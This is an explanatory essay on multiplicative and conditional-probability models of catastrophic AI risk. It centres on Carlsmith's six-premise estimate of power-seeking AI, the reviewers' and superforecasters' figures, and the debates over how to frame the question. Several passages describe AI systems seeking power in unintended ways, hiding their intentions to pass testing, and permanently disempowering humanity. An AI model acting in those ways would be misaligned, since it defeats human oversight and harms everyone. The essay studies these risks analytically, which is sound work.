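# Multiplicative and Proportional Models of Catastrophic AI Risk: What They Can Establish and Whether They Can Be Validated

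## Formulas that multiply risk factors, and the kinds there are

A multiplicative risk model is a formula that expresses a risk as the product of several factors, such as the chance that somebody attempts an attack, the chance that the attempt succeeds and the harm that would follow. Engineers have long used such formulas for nuclear reactors, spacecraft and chemical plants. More recently, researchers have applied them to catastrophic AI risk, meaning the possibility that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, harm on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic or a crippling attack on a power grid. The most extreme case is existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

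Formulas that multiply risk factors are appealing because they seem to replace a question nobody can answer with smaller ones that might be answerable. Nobody has data on how often advanced AI destroys a civilisation, but there is some evidence on smaller questions, such as how well a model writes malicious code or how often attackers get past a firewall. How useful such a formula is depends on what the multiplication represents. In writing about AI risk, it can represent a law of probability, a calculation of average losses, or just the loose idea that the factors interact.

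### Probability and expected loss

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguish two common meanings of "probability". They call the outcome of repeated trials, like the share of heads in 10,000 tosses, a *frequency*, and use *probability* to mean a degree of confidence. They define the scale with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you have that a blind draw will yield number 632 or lower, and a person who gives a horse that probability of winning tomorrow has the same confidence in the horse. An event that can happen only once can therefore have a probability. On their view, probability is meant for cases where data are lacking, so a lack of data is not a reason to avoid using it.

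Arguments about AI catastrophe need this sense of "probability", but a probability stated in this sense can be sincere, consistent and badly wrong. When the event is a one-off, counting outcomes can't reveal the error.

A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B given that A has happened. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). Rearranging that definition and extending it to a third event gives the chain rule:

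P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The rule holds without any assumption of independence. Two events are independent when learning whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, and you can multiply their unconditional probabilities only in that case. For example, if a storm tonight has probability 0.1, a power cut has probability 0.02 overall, and a power cut given a storm has probability 0.15, then the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. Treating the two as independent would give 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, which is too small by a factor of 7.5.

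Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, notes that engineers usually state probabilities per year and damage in money, so expected loss comes out in euros per year. Checking the units is the quickest way to tell what kind of formula it is.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering practice of estimating accident probabilities from modelled sequences of failures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, carry it over to general-purpose AI systems. An assessor starts from some property of the system, such as knowledge of biochemistry, traces a path from there to a harm, and estimates how likely each step is. To combine the steps they offer a formula, which they describe as simplified:

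P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

This is the chain rule with three events. The last condition is short for "exists and misused", because a capability must exist before anyone can misuse it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the scenario has a probability of 0.001.

This formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so no discovery about AI could refute it. If its result is wrong, either an input is wrong or the three events together are not the scenario the assessor had in mind.

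A badly worded question can produce a wrong input. Suppose the assessor asks an expert for "the probability of misuse" and forgets to add "assuming the capability exists". An expert who holds the invented values above will answer 0.05 instead of 0.1, because she has already multiplied by the 0.5 probability that the capability will exist. The assessor then multiplies by 0.5 again, so the result is half what it should be.

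The events can also fail to match the scenario in how often they happen. "Misused" might mean misused once or misused a thousand times, and the chance of harm is very different in each case. If the estimate covers five years, the last factor has to be the chance of harm from all the misuse in those five years. Wisakanto and colleagues warn about this when they tell assessors to consider how often opportunities arise, as well as how one step depends on another.

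A single chain is also conjunctive, meaning that every condition must hold for disaster to follow, so an added step cannot raise its probability. The danger as a whole is usually disjunctive because any one of several paths is enough, and including another path can only increase the total or leave it unchanged. The formula above covers harm through misuse. An AI system that does damage by accident, or that acts against its operators' wishes, needs its own chain, and the assessor can add the chains' probabilities only if the scenarios do not overlap. So a tiny product from a long chain may show that one path is unlikely, but it doesn't show how many other paths there are. Kaplan and Garrick proposed a catch-all category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, with the years of operation without such a scenario as evidence of its frequency. That evidence has some value for a reactor design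 with a long record, but much less for AI systems that developers replace every few months.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose probability bands rather than exact probabilities, which they think would be falsely precise for events without precedent. The bands fall by orders of magnitude, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 at the top to odds lower than one in a trillion at the bottom. The chain rule works just as well on bands, but the result is a range.

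### Frequency, success and harm

A chain gives a probability but not an amount of harm. When attacks recur, an analyst can count them and estimate their cost. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, does this for AI-assisted cybercrime. It multiplies the frequency of the events that set off an attack by the probability that the whole sequence then runs through and by the resulting harm.

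Here is an invented case of the same form. AI assistance doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success by half.

| All figures invented | Without AI assistance | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks per year | 2 | 6 |
| Harm per successful attack | $10 million | $10 million |
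| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $60 million |

The left-hand column is the baseline, the risk without AI assistance. The uplift, the increase that AI assistance causes, is $40 million a year. More attempts alone would have added $20 million and better odds alone $10 million. The remaining $10 million arises only when both change, because the two changes multiply. How much of the uplift comes from better odds therefore depends on which change is counted first.

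Unlike a chain of probabilities, this formula has units, which cancel to dollars per year. It is correct as long as each figure is an average over the right group. The 2% must be the average over all attempts, and the $10 million must be the average over successful attacks. If skilled attackers succeed more often and also do more damage, averaging the harm over all attempts would give too low a figure.

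Forecasting with the formula requires a bigger assumption, that the factors the analyst did not change will stay the same. The right-hand column keeps 20 actors and $10 million per success, but AI might attract new attackers or help defenders limit the damage, and the laws of probability don't determine whether either will happen.

The expected number of attacks is not a probability either. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, without AI assistance and 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%, with it. The expected loss triples, but the chance of any loss rises by only about 13 percentage points, so "AI triples the risk" and "AI hardly changes the risk" could both be fair descriptions of this invented case, depending on which quantity "risk" refers to.

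Omitting a factor can distort a result more than estimating one poorly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four senses of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequence. To illustrate the last, it multiplies a 1% chance of wrong medical advice from a language model by an average liability claim of $500,000, for an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. The example is meant just to show how people use the word, but its arithmetic holds only if every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. If one error in a hundred led to a claim (an invented rate), the expected cost would be $50 per consultation.

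### Equations whose terms have no units

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to work out how their projects bear on existential risk, give an equation that looks much like the others:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard means how severe and how common a source of danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems are subject to it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The paper calls the equation "notional" and says the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". "Notional" is the right label because nobody has a unit for the hazard of a chlorine tank, or for that hazard times the exposure of a nearby village, so the equation doesn't produce a number that could be wrong.

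The equation supplies a list of places to intervene. A chemical company can switch to less dangerous substances (hazard), build far from towns (exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same list to sort AI safety research. Robustness research, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations, reduces vulnerability. Monitoring reduces exposure. Alignment research, which tries to make the systems themselves less dangerous, reduces hazard, and work on the institutions around AI can reduce all three.

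*AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) explicitly offers the decomposition of risk into three components only as a way to find interventions, not as a definition of risk. It does hold that, as multiplication implies, there is no risk if any component is absent. That condition makes sense without units, but the claim that halving vulnerability halves the risk requires at least a stated way to measure vulnerability. Many risk scoring scales also leave the measurement of their components undefined.

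The guide goes wrong when it treats the notional equation as a calculation. It adds a fourth term, "ability to cope", and divides by it. The guide argues that if humans lose control of a powerful AI system, the ability to cope may be zero, and so the risk of such permanent events is "limitlessly great". But the terms have no numerical values, so they can't be divided. Taken literally, the result would also be useless, because every irrecoverable event would be infinitely risky whether its probability was one in two or one in a trillion. The underlying point, that nobody gets a second try after an irrecoverable disaster, is sensible but doesn't need an equation.

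It is easy to switch from one kind of formula to another without noticing. *Risk Decomposition*, a section of the online textbook AI Safety Book, starts with the example of icy roads and writes the risk as the probability of a crash times its severity, which an insurer could calculate from accident records. It then presents hazard, exposure and vulnerability as "a more detailed equation". This version is more detailed as a checklist but less so as a calculation, because it drops the terms that had units.

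### Probability times consequence, and what it leaves out

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common saying that risk is probability times consequence, because multiplying makes a rare, vast loss look the same as a frequent, small one. They thought these were "clearly not the same thing at all". Their objection applies even when every factor has a unit and a well-measured value.

Two hypothetical factories illustrate the problem. Factory A loses $20 million every year. Factory B has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $20 billion, and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected loss of $20 million a year. An owner with $1 billion in reserve could cover A's losses for decades, but B's loss would bankrupt them. B also has about a 90% chance of going a century without a loss, so an inspector who saw no loss in that time could hardly tell whether the annual odds were one in a thousand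 or one in a hundred thousand.

WASH-740, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that a severe nuclear reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to put the probability in the range of one in a million per reactor per year, and conceded that nobody would ever know it exactly. Multiplying the property damage by this probability gives an expected loss of $7,000 per reactor per year. That figure obscures how large the accident would be, and it depends on the commission's uncertain probability.

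Kaplan and Garrick therefore defined risk by the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario gets a line in a table with its description *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the entire table:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Ordering the scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, produces a curve that gives the chance of suffering at least a given level of damage. Expected loss is the mean of the distribution this curve describes, whereas Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the curve itself. They also asked for a family of curves, because analysts are usually unsure of the frequencies as well. Paté-Cornell (2025), writing on quantitative risk analysis, still cites their definition and describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes.

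The average is sometimes enough for making a decision. In the invented cyberattack example, the expected loss with AI assistance is $60 million a year. A defence that costs $5 million a year and cuts the success rate from 3% to 1.5% would reduce that expected loss by $30 million a year. If the losses are frequent and no single one could ruin whoever pays for them, they will come out near the average over time, and drawing the curve would not change the choice. Zanotti and colleagues say that combining probability and severity is simple, easy to apply and a good fit with standard theories of rational choice. The table can also provide an average, since TU Delft notes that expected loss is one of several measures an analyst can compute from it.

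A defender of multiplication can also argue that the problem is measuring losses in dollars. If losing $20 billion at once is more than a thousand times as bad as losing $20 million, the losses can be given scores that reflect this. Multiplying those scores by the probabilities then ranks factory B as worse than factory A. Kaplan and Garrick describe this method but object that it comes "at the cost of a great loss of information". Somebody had to decide how much worse the larger loss is, and a reader who sees only the total cannot recover that decision or disagree with it. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly warn against reducing an AI assessment to one number for a whole system, although their report card displays the single highest risk level alongside the detail.

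The objection is much weaker for existential catastrophe, because the harm is roughly the same in every scenario that counts, so comparing expected losses amounts to comparing probabilities. This is why the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises, can give a probability without a loss figure. But a disaster that killed a billion people would add nothing to the estimated risk if the survivors eventually recovered.

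## The six-premise estimate of risk from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The worry is that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI system with flawed goals might try to gain power and stop people from taking it back. The report multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities and publishes the value of each. A dozen reviewers and a group of experienced forecasters have put their own values into the same chain, which makes it a good case for examining what such a product can establish.

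The argument concerns AI systems that are "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware", which Carlsmith calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

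| Premise | What it claims will happen by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
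| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for timelines draws on other people's research into AI progress, which his report doesn't discuss, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. He doubts the incentives premise mostly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the valuable work, so nobody would need a system that plans and understands power.

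The third premise is that a system that doesn't seek power in the situations it meets will be much harder to build than a flawed system that people still want to deploy. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but the premise covers only situations the system will actually meet. He gives the premise a probability of only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to expose many flawed systems before release. A system could pass by hiding its intentions, but he isn't sure how common that would be.

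On the fourth premise, he expects smaller failures to come first and prompt some response, but he also expects less careful developers to press ahead and others to follow them. The fifth premise, that humanity loses control altogether, is a large step from the fourth, which requires a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina. He admits that he has not thought much about the sixth.

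The 40% in the fifth row is Carlsmith's probability that AI disempowers humanity if the first four premises are true. His overall probability of disempowerment by this route is 5.4%.

Carlsmith also warns that the numbers are unstable. In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he reported that low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but the note gives no new values for the individual premises.

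### Certainty about the first two premises

Suppose a reader is now sure that APS systems will be feasible well before 2070 and that companies have strong incentives to build them. Setting the first two premises to 1 leaves:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

If the first two premises were certain, the estimate would nearly double, to just under 10%. So if Carlsmith's revised estimate for the six-premise route is above 10%, he must have raised at least one of the last four values.

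Setting two factors to 1 and leaving the rest alone is only a partial update, because the later factors may depend on when the systems arrive. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty is in effect an average over all the arrival dates he thought possible before 2070. In an invented example, the probability is 60% if the systems arrive before 2035 and 30% if they arrive later, and an early arrival has a one-in-three chance, so the average is 40%. Anyone who learns that the systems will arrive early should use 60%, and the total becomes 14.8% instead of 9.9%.

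An early arrival probably raises the later factors. It leaves less time for research on controlling AI systems, and Carlsmith doubts the third premise partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress. It also leaves more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong. But he expects developers to spend years working with systems that are just capable enough to qualify, and to learn from them what goes wrong. If early systems are weak and their failures are small and visible, the later factors could fall.

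How much a person should change their risk estimate also depends on what they already believed. In a later essay, Carlsmith describes people who become much more worried about AI after trying a new model such as GPT-4. He says this makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon. But someone who already gave the timelines premise a 95% probability would barely raise their overall estimate by increasing it to 100%.

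### The same premises with other people's numbers

Twelve reviewers, ten of them named, gave their own probabilities for the argument. Among them, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave his in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), and the forecaster Eli Lifland gave his in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

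Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, later answered nearly the same questions through the company Good Judgment. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and made their final changes in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians.

In the table below, "Product" is the six values multiplied together, and the last column gives each person's own overall estimate, which they did not have to calculate from the premises.

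| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Own overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
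| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
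| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The incentives premise contributes little to the spread in the estimates, since everyone except the philosopher David Thorstad put it at 50% or more. Other premises contribute more to the gap between the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance. Their products differ by a factor of about 108. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 5, disempowerment for 3.2, timelines for 2.6 and high-impact failures for 1.8, while the other two premises together contribute a factor of only about 1.5. Garfinkel thinks it may prove easy in practice to select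 for systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo thinks that alignment will be hard and that the early warnings other people count on may never come in a useful form.

Thorstad's estimate is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. His probability is 400 times lower for alignment difficulty and 80 times lower for disempowerment. He wanted more argument for the claim that the AI systems in question would tend to seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity would be disempowered permanently.

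A low total can also come from timelines alone. The philosopher David Wallace's total is about 2%, but setting the first two premises to 1 raises it to 21%, so he is much less optimistic about what APS systems would do than his total suggests.

The first anonymous reviewer puts only 10% on the fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage, but 90% on the fifth, disempowerment given that much damage. Soares thinks that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. On that view, the fifth probability should be high whatever the fourth is. Carlsmith replied that he had some sympathy with this and had been thinking about revising his fifth value.

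The superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. But if those premises hold, his numbers imply about a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, while theirs imply one in 200. Most of this difference comes from the disempowerment premise, which he puts at 40% and they put at 5%.

They also put only 40% on the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith sees that premise as largely a matter of ethics, where he is less inclined to defer to forecasters. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates only to 0.5%, so the premise explains little of the disagreement.

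Their own overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their medians. This doesn't necessarily mean any individual was inconsistent, because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. In an invented example with three forecasters and two premises, the first forecaster says 90% and 10%, the second 10% and 90%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

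Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 65%, but his probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%. Aggregation can't explain the gap, because both figures come from one person. The higher figure could include disasters outside the six premises. Kokotajlo also told Carlsmith that he was worried about the "multi-stage fallacy", a suspected tendency for people's estimates to be too low when a claim is split into many steps.

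The superforecasters also put 40% on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, 6% on an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. That 6% is compatible with their 1% because it is conditional on AGI arriving and covers another 130 years. Their 40% for AGI is also compatible with 80% for APS systems because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

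Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. Those are reasonable grounds for caution, but the second also applies to him, since he has no record on such questions either. He concedes that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for concern about AI.

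Some of the spread in the table may come from reviewers interpreting the premises differently. The reviewer questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims". One superforecaster gave two sets of answers for two readings of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them. Soares said he was using his own, broader idea of a dangerous system instead of Carlsmith's definition, so his 90% on the third premise and Carlsmith's 40% are partly answers to different questions.

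### A lower bound on the total risk

If the six values are right, the product is the probability that all six premises come true. The total probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 has another term:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(catastrophe, with at least one premise false)

The second term can't be negative, so the product is a lower bound on the total. Carlsmith says this and gives examples of cases the premises leave out. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Someone might deploy one by accident, even though deploying it never looked attractive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway.

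He adds "a percentage point or two" to the total for such cases, which would make them between 16% and 28% of the risk from power-seeking AI. When commenters on the draft pressed him, he said he didn't see his two main examples as more than about half of the risk, which would allow the total to be up to about twice the product. His reason is that nearly any such scenario satisfies the last three premises, because it has to involve great damage, disempowerment and a catastrophic result, so only the earlier premises leave much room for exceptions.

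The estimate covers only catastrophes before 2070 from misaligned AI systems that seek power. It leaves out catastrophes that people cause using obedient AI systems and failures that don't involve power-seeking. Lifland assigns 30% to the six premises together and about 35–40% to existential catastrophe involving AI by any route.

The bound depends on the six input values, however. Garfinkel could accept every step of the reasoning above and still deny that the total risk is at least 5%, because he thinks several of those values are too high.

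Probability theory can also show whether a person's estimates are consistent. Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument, in which APS systems become feasible (65%), alignment is much harder than building tempting but flawed systems (35%), and deployed systems then disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%). These multiply to 4.6%, which is lower than the 5.1% from the six original premises. But the shorter version can't be less probable, because if all six premises are true, these three must be true as well. Carlsmith rounds both products to 5% and says that small differences are in the noise, so the inconsistency is harmless.

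### Whether disaster or survival needs everything to go a certain way

In Carlsmith's model, humanity avoids disaster by this route if any one of the six premises fails. Soares objects that this gets the situation backwards, because survival requires many things to go right. He thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate comes largely from the choice to break disaster, rather than survival, into conditions.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against framing effects by also writing the argument in positive terms. In that version, he asks for the probability that each premise *fails*, given that the earlier ones held. There is a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible. If they do, there is a 20% chance that strong incentives are missing, which adds 13 points, and so on down the list:

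35% + 13% + 31.2% + 7.3% + 8.1% + 0.3% = 94.9%

Soares replies that this changes nothing, and he is right. The positive version describes the same six branches as six separate ways to be safe, so it is disjunctive and has to give 1 minus the original answer. He wanted a *conjunctive* argument for survival, and he wrote one as an illustration. In it, humanity is alive in 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem turns out to be pretty easy (75%) and the research culture handles it competently (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stresses that these are not his own numbers. He uses them to show how somebody trying to sound moderate about each step can reach a very gloomy conclusion.

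Carlsmith replies that the calculation depends on whether humanity needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years of preparation, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival were certain when all three conditions hold and had a 30% chance (an invented figure) when at least one is missing, the overall chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, about double the original figure.

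He also argues that some claims are conjunctive no matter who describes them. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, which anyone estimating its probability should break into parts. For AI risk, he thinks at least three questions are separate: whether the systems will arrive, whether aligning them will be a real problem, and whether people will fail to solve it. A reasonable person can be unsure about each for different reasons, so he rejects the charge that a three-step version adds steps just to get a low number.

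Soares agrees that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others disjunctive, but he considers the argument for survival conjunctive. At this point the dispute is more about the world than about method, because it depends on how much humanity has to get right. Survival requires little if one good safety technique would protect everyone, but a great deal if every developer in the world has to be careful indefinitely.

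Lifland makes a related complaint, mainly about psychology. He compares the future of AI to a strategy board game, in which players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of victory. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine a disaster and judge whether it will happen. Lifland would rather ask how likely humanity is to reach a stable position in which nobody will deploy an AI system that disempowers people. He accepts that asking about disaster "should technically be fine", but he thinks it leads readers to picture only one or a few AI systems and forget how many developers there may be.

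An invented example shows the size of the mistake he has in mind. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A reader who pictures a single developer might answer 5%, but is more likely to notice the problem if asked for the chance that none of the 20 ever does.

Carlsmith answered that a full "win state" is too broad a target for his report, because it would bring in misuse of well-behaved AI, disappointing futures without a catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that a state in which no actor deploys a disempowering system is necessary, and that the report could have made this clearer. Lifland replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes needs to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

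Neither of them offers an experiment testing whether readers' estimates change with the question. The table shows that the six premises don't force a low answer, since Lifland got 30% from them and Kokotajlo got 44%. It doesn't show what either would have estimated if the questions had been about survival.

### Why neither framing is neutral

The probabilities of disaster and of no disaster must add up to 1, so a perfectly consistent person who considered every possibility would reach the same answer by estimating either one. Real arguments cover only some of the possibilities, and an argument's framing affects how the rest are counted.

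Carlsmith's premises are together *sufficient* for catastrophe, so multiplying their probabilities gives a minimum for the chance of catastrophe. The remaining 95% covers every other future, including disasters by routes that the premises leave out, but it is very easy to read it as the chance of being safe. Soares's three conditions are supposed to be *necessary* for survival, so multiplying their probabilities gives a maximum for the chance of survival, and the remaining 77.5% is all disaster. If the conditions aren't strictly necessary, that remainder also includes futures in which people survive by some unlisted means, which a careless reader would count as disasters.

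So it matters which outcome people should expect by default. In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, argued that a 5% probability of disaster is no more cautious than a 95% probability, because it means being 95% confident that no such disaster will happen. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed, writing that "X happens" and "X doesn't happen" are not symmetrical when X is very specific, because most events that specific never occur. If an argument is the only reason to take such an event seriously, it is sensible to ask how likely the argument is to be right, and this one depends on several claims being true.

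Christiano's point is a good reason to start low, but he added that a different argument might explain several of the steps at once, in which case people should estimate the probability of that common explanation instead. Bensinger thought that disaster was the natural projection from current facts and that avoiding it would take a surprise. Choosing a default therefore requires a judgement about AI that the multiplication can't supply.

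Disjunctive arguments can also mislead. Gregory Lewis, a forecaster who joined the same discussion, noted that someone who lists several "not-too-improbable" paths to an outcome may wrongly conclude that the outcome is very likely. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, describes both kinds of model as simplifications, since real disasters can combine the two.

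Writing a conjunctive account of each outcome, as Soares suggests, is useful even for people who reject his conclusion. Suppose somebody accepts Carlsmith's 5% as the total risk and Soares's three conditions as strictly necessary for survival, with the illustrative values above. They are then committed to saying that the chance of disaster is both 5% and at least 77.5%. To be consistent, they have to find much more risk outside the six premises, admit that humanity could survive without meeting all three conditions, or change some of the probabilities.

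## Whether splitting a forecast into steps makes it more accurate

The "multi-stage fallacy" that worried Kokotajlo is an objection to the whole practice of multiplying steps. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets it out. A forecaster lists the stages that must happen before some outcome, assigns each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky objects that anyone can get a small number this way for almost any outcome, including ones that go on to happen.

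Several mistakes can make the final probability too low. A forecaster may estimate a late stage from what she believes today, when she should assume that all the earlier stages have happened. Even people who know this rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than witnessing one. People also tend to give middling probabilities. Giving 75% to a nearly certain stage makes the product of the probabilities too low, and every added stage lowers it further, so a motivated sceptic has a reason to keep adding them. The estimate will also be too low if the outcome can happen without some of the listed stages.

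The error from cautious answers grows quickly with the number of steps. In this invented example, each step has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, but the forecaster says 75% each time.

| Number of steps | Correct product | Forecaster's product | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 42% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 53% | 18% | 3 |
| 12 | 28% | 3% | 9 |

The same habit can also make a product too large. If a step has a 1% chance and the forecaster gives it 10% because she is reluctant to go lower, that step alone makes the product ten times too large. The fallacy is a danger mainly for chains in which each step is quite likely.

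*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which multiplies many factors to estimate when AI will transform the economy, concedes that with such a structure "small probabilities are nearly guaranteed". This slightly overstates the problem, since Soares's answers to Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 69%. But ten steps must average about 93% each to reach even 50%, and few people are comfortable giving ten answers that high.

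### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician famous for predicting American elections. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He named six stages that Trump would have to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In an extract that Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces, he explains that the 2% is what you get by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each one:

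0.5⁶ = 0.0156

Trump won the nomination. In Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, Peter Bruce, who founded an institute for statistics education, objects that the choice of six stages was arbitrary. With the same 50% chance at each stage, four stages would have given a 6% chance overall and eight would have given 0.4%. He adds that a stage with two possible outcomes isn't necessarily a coin flip, and that success at one stage can change the odds at the next.

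A 50% chance at each of six stages is too low for an average candidate. Seventeen prominent Republicans entered the race, and one of them was almost certain to be nominated. If each had a 50% chance at every stage, their chances of nomination would have added up to only 27%. For the total to reach 100%, an average candidate would need about a 62% chance at each stage.

Trump's victory is evidence against Silver's 2% estimate but doesn't prove it wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. An estimate of 12% would have given the result six times the probability, so someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now favour 12% by six to one. The example doesn't test splitting forecasts into stages, because a bad direct guess could have failed in the same way. Yudkowsky also chose it after seeing the forecast fail, and people are less likely to remember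 staged forecasts that correctly dismissed a losing candidate.

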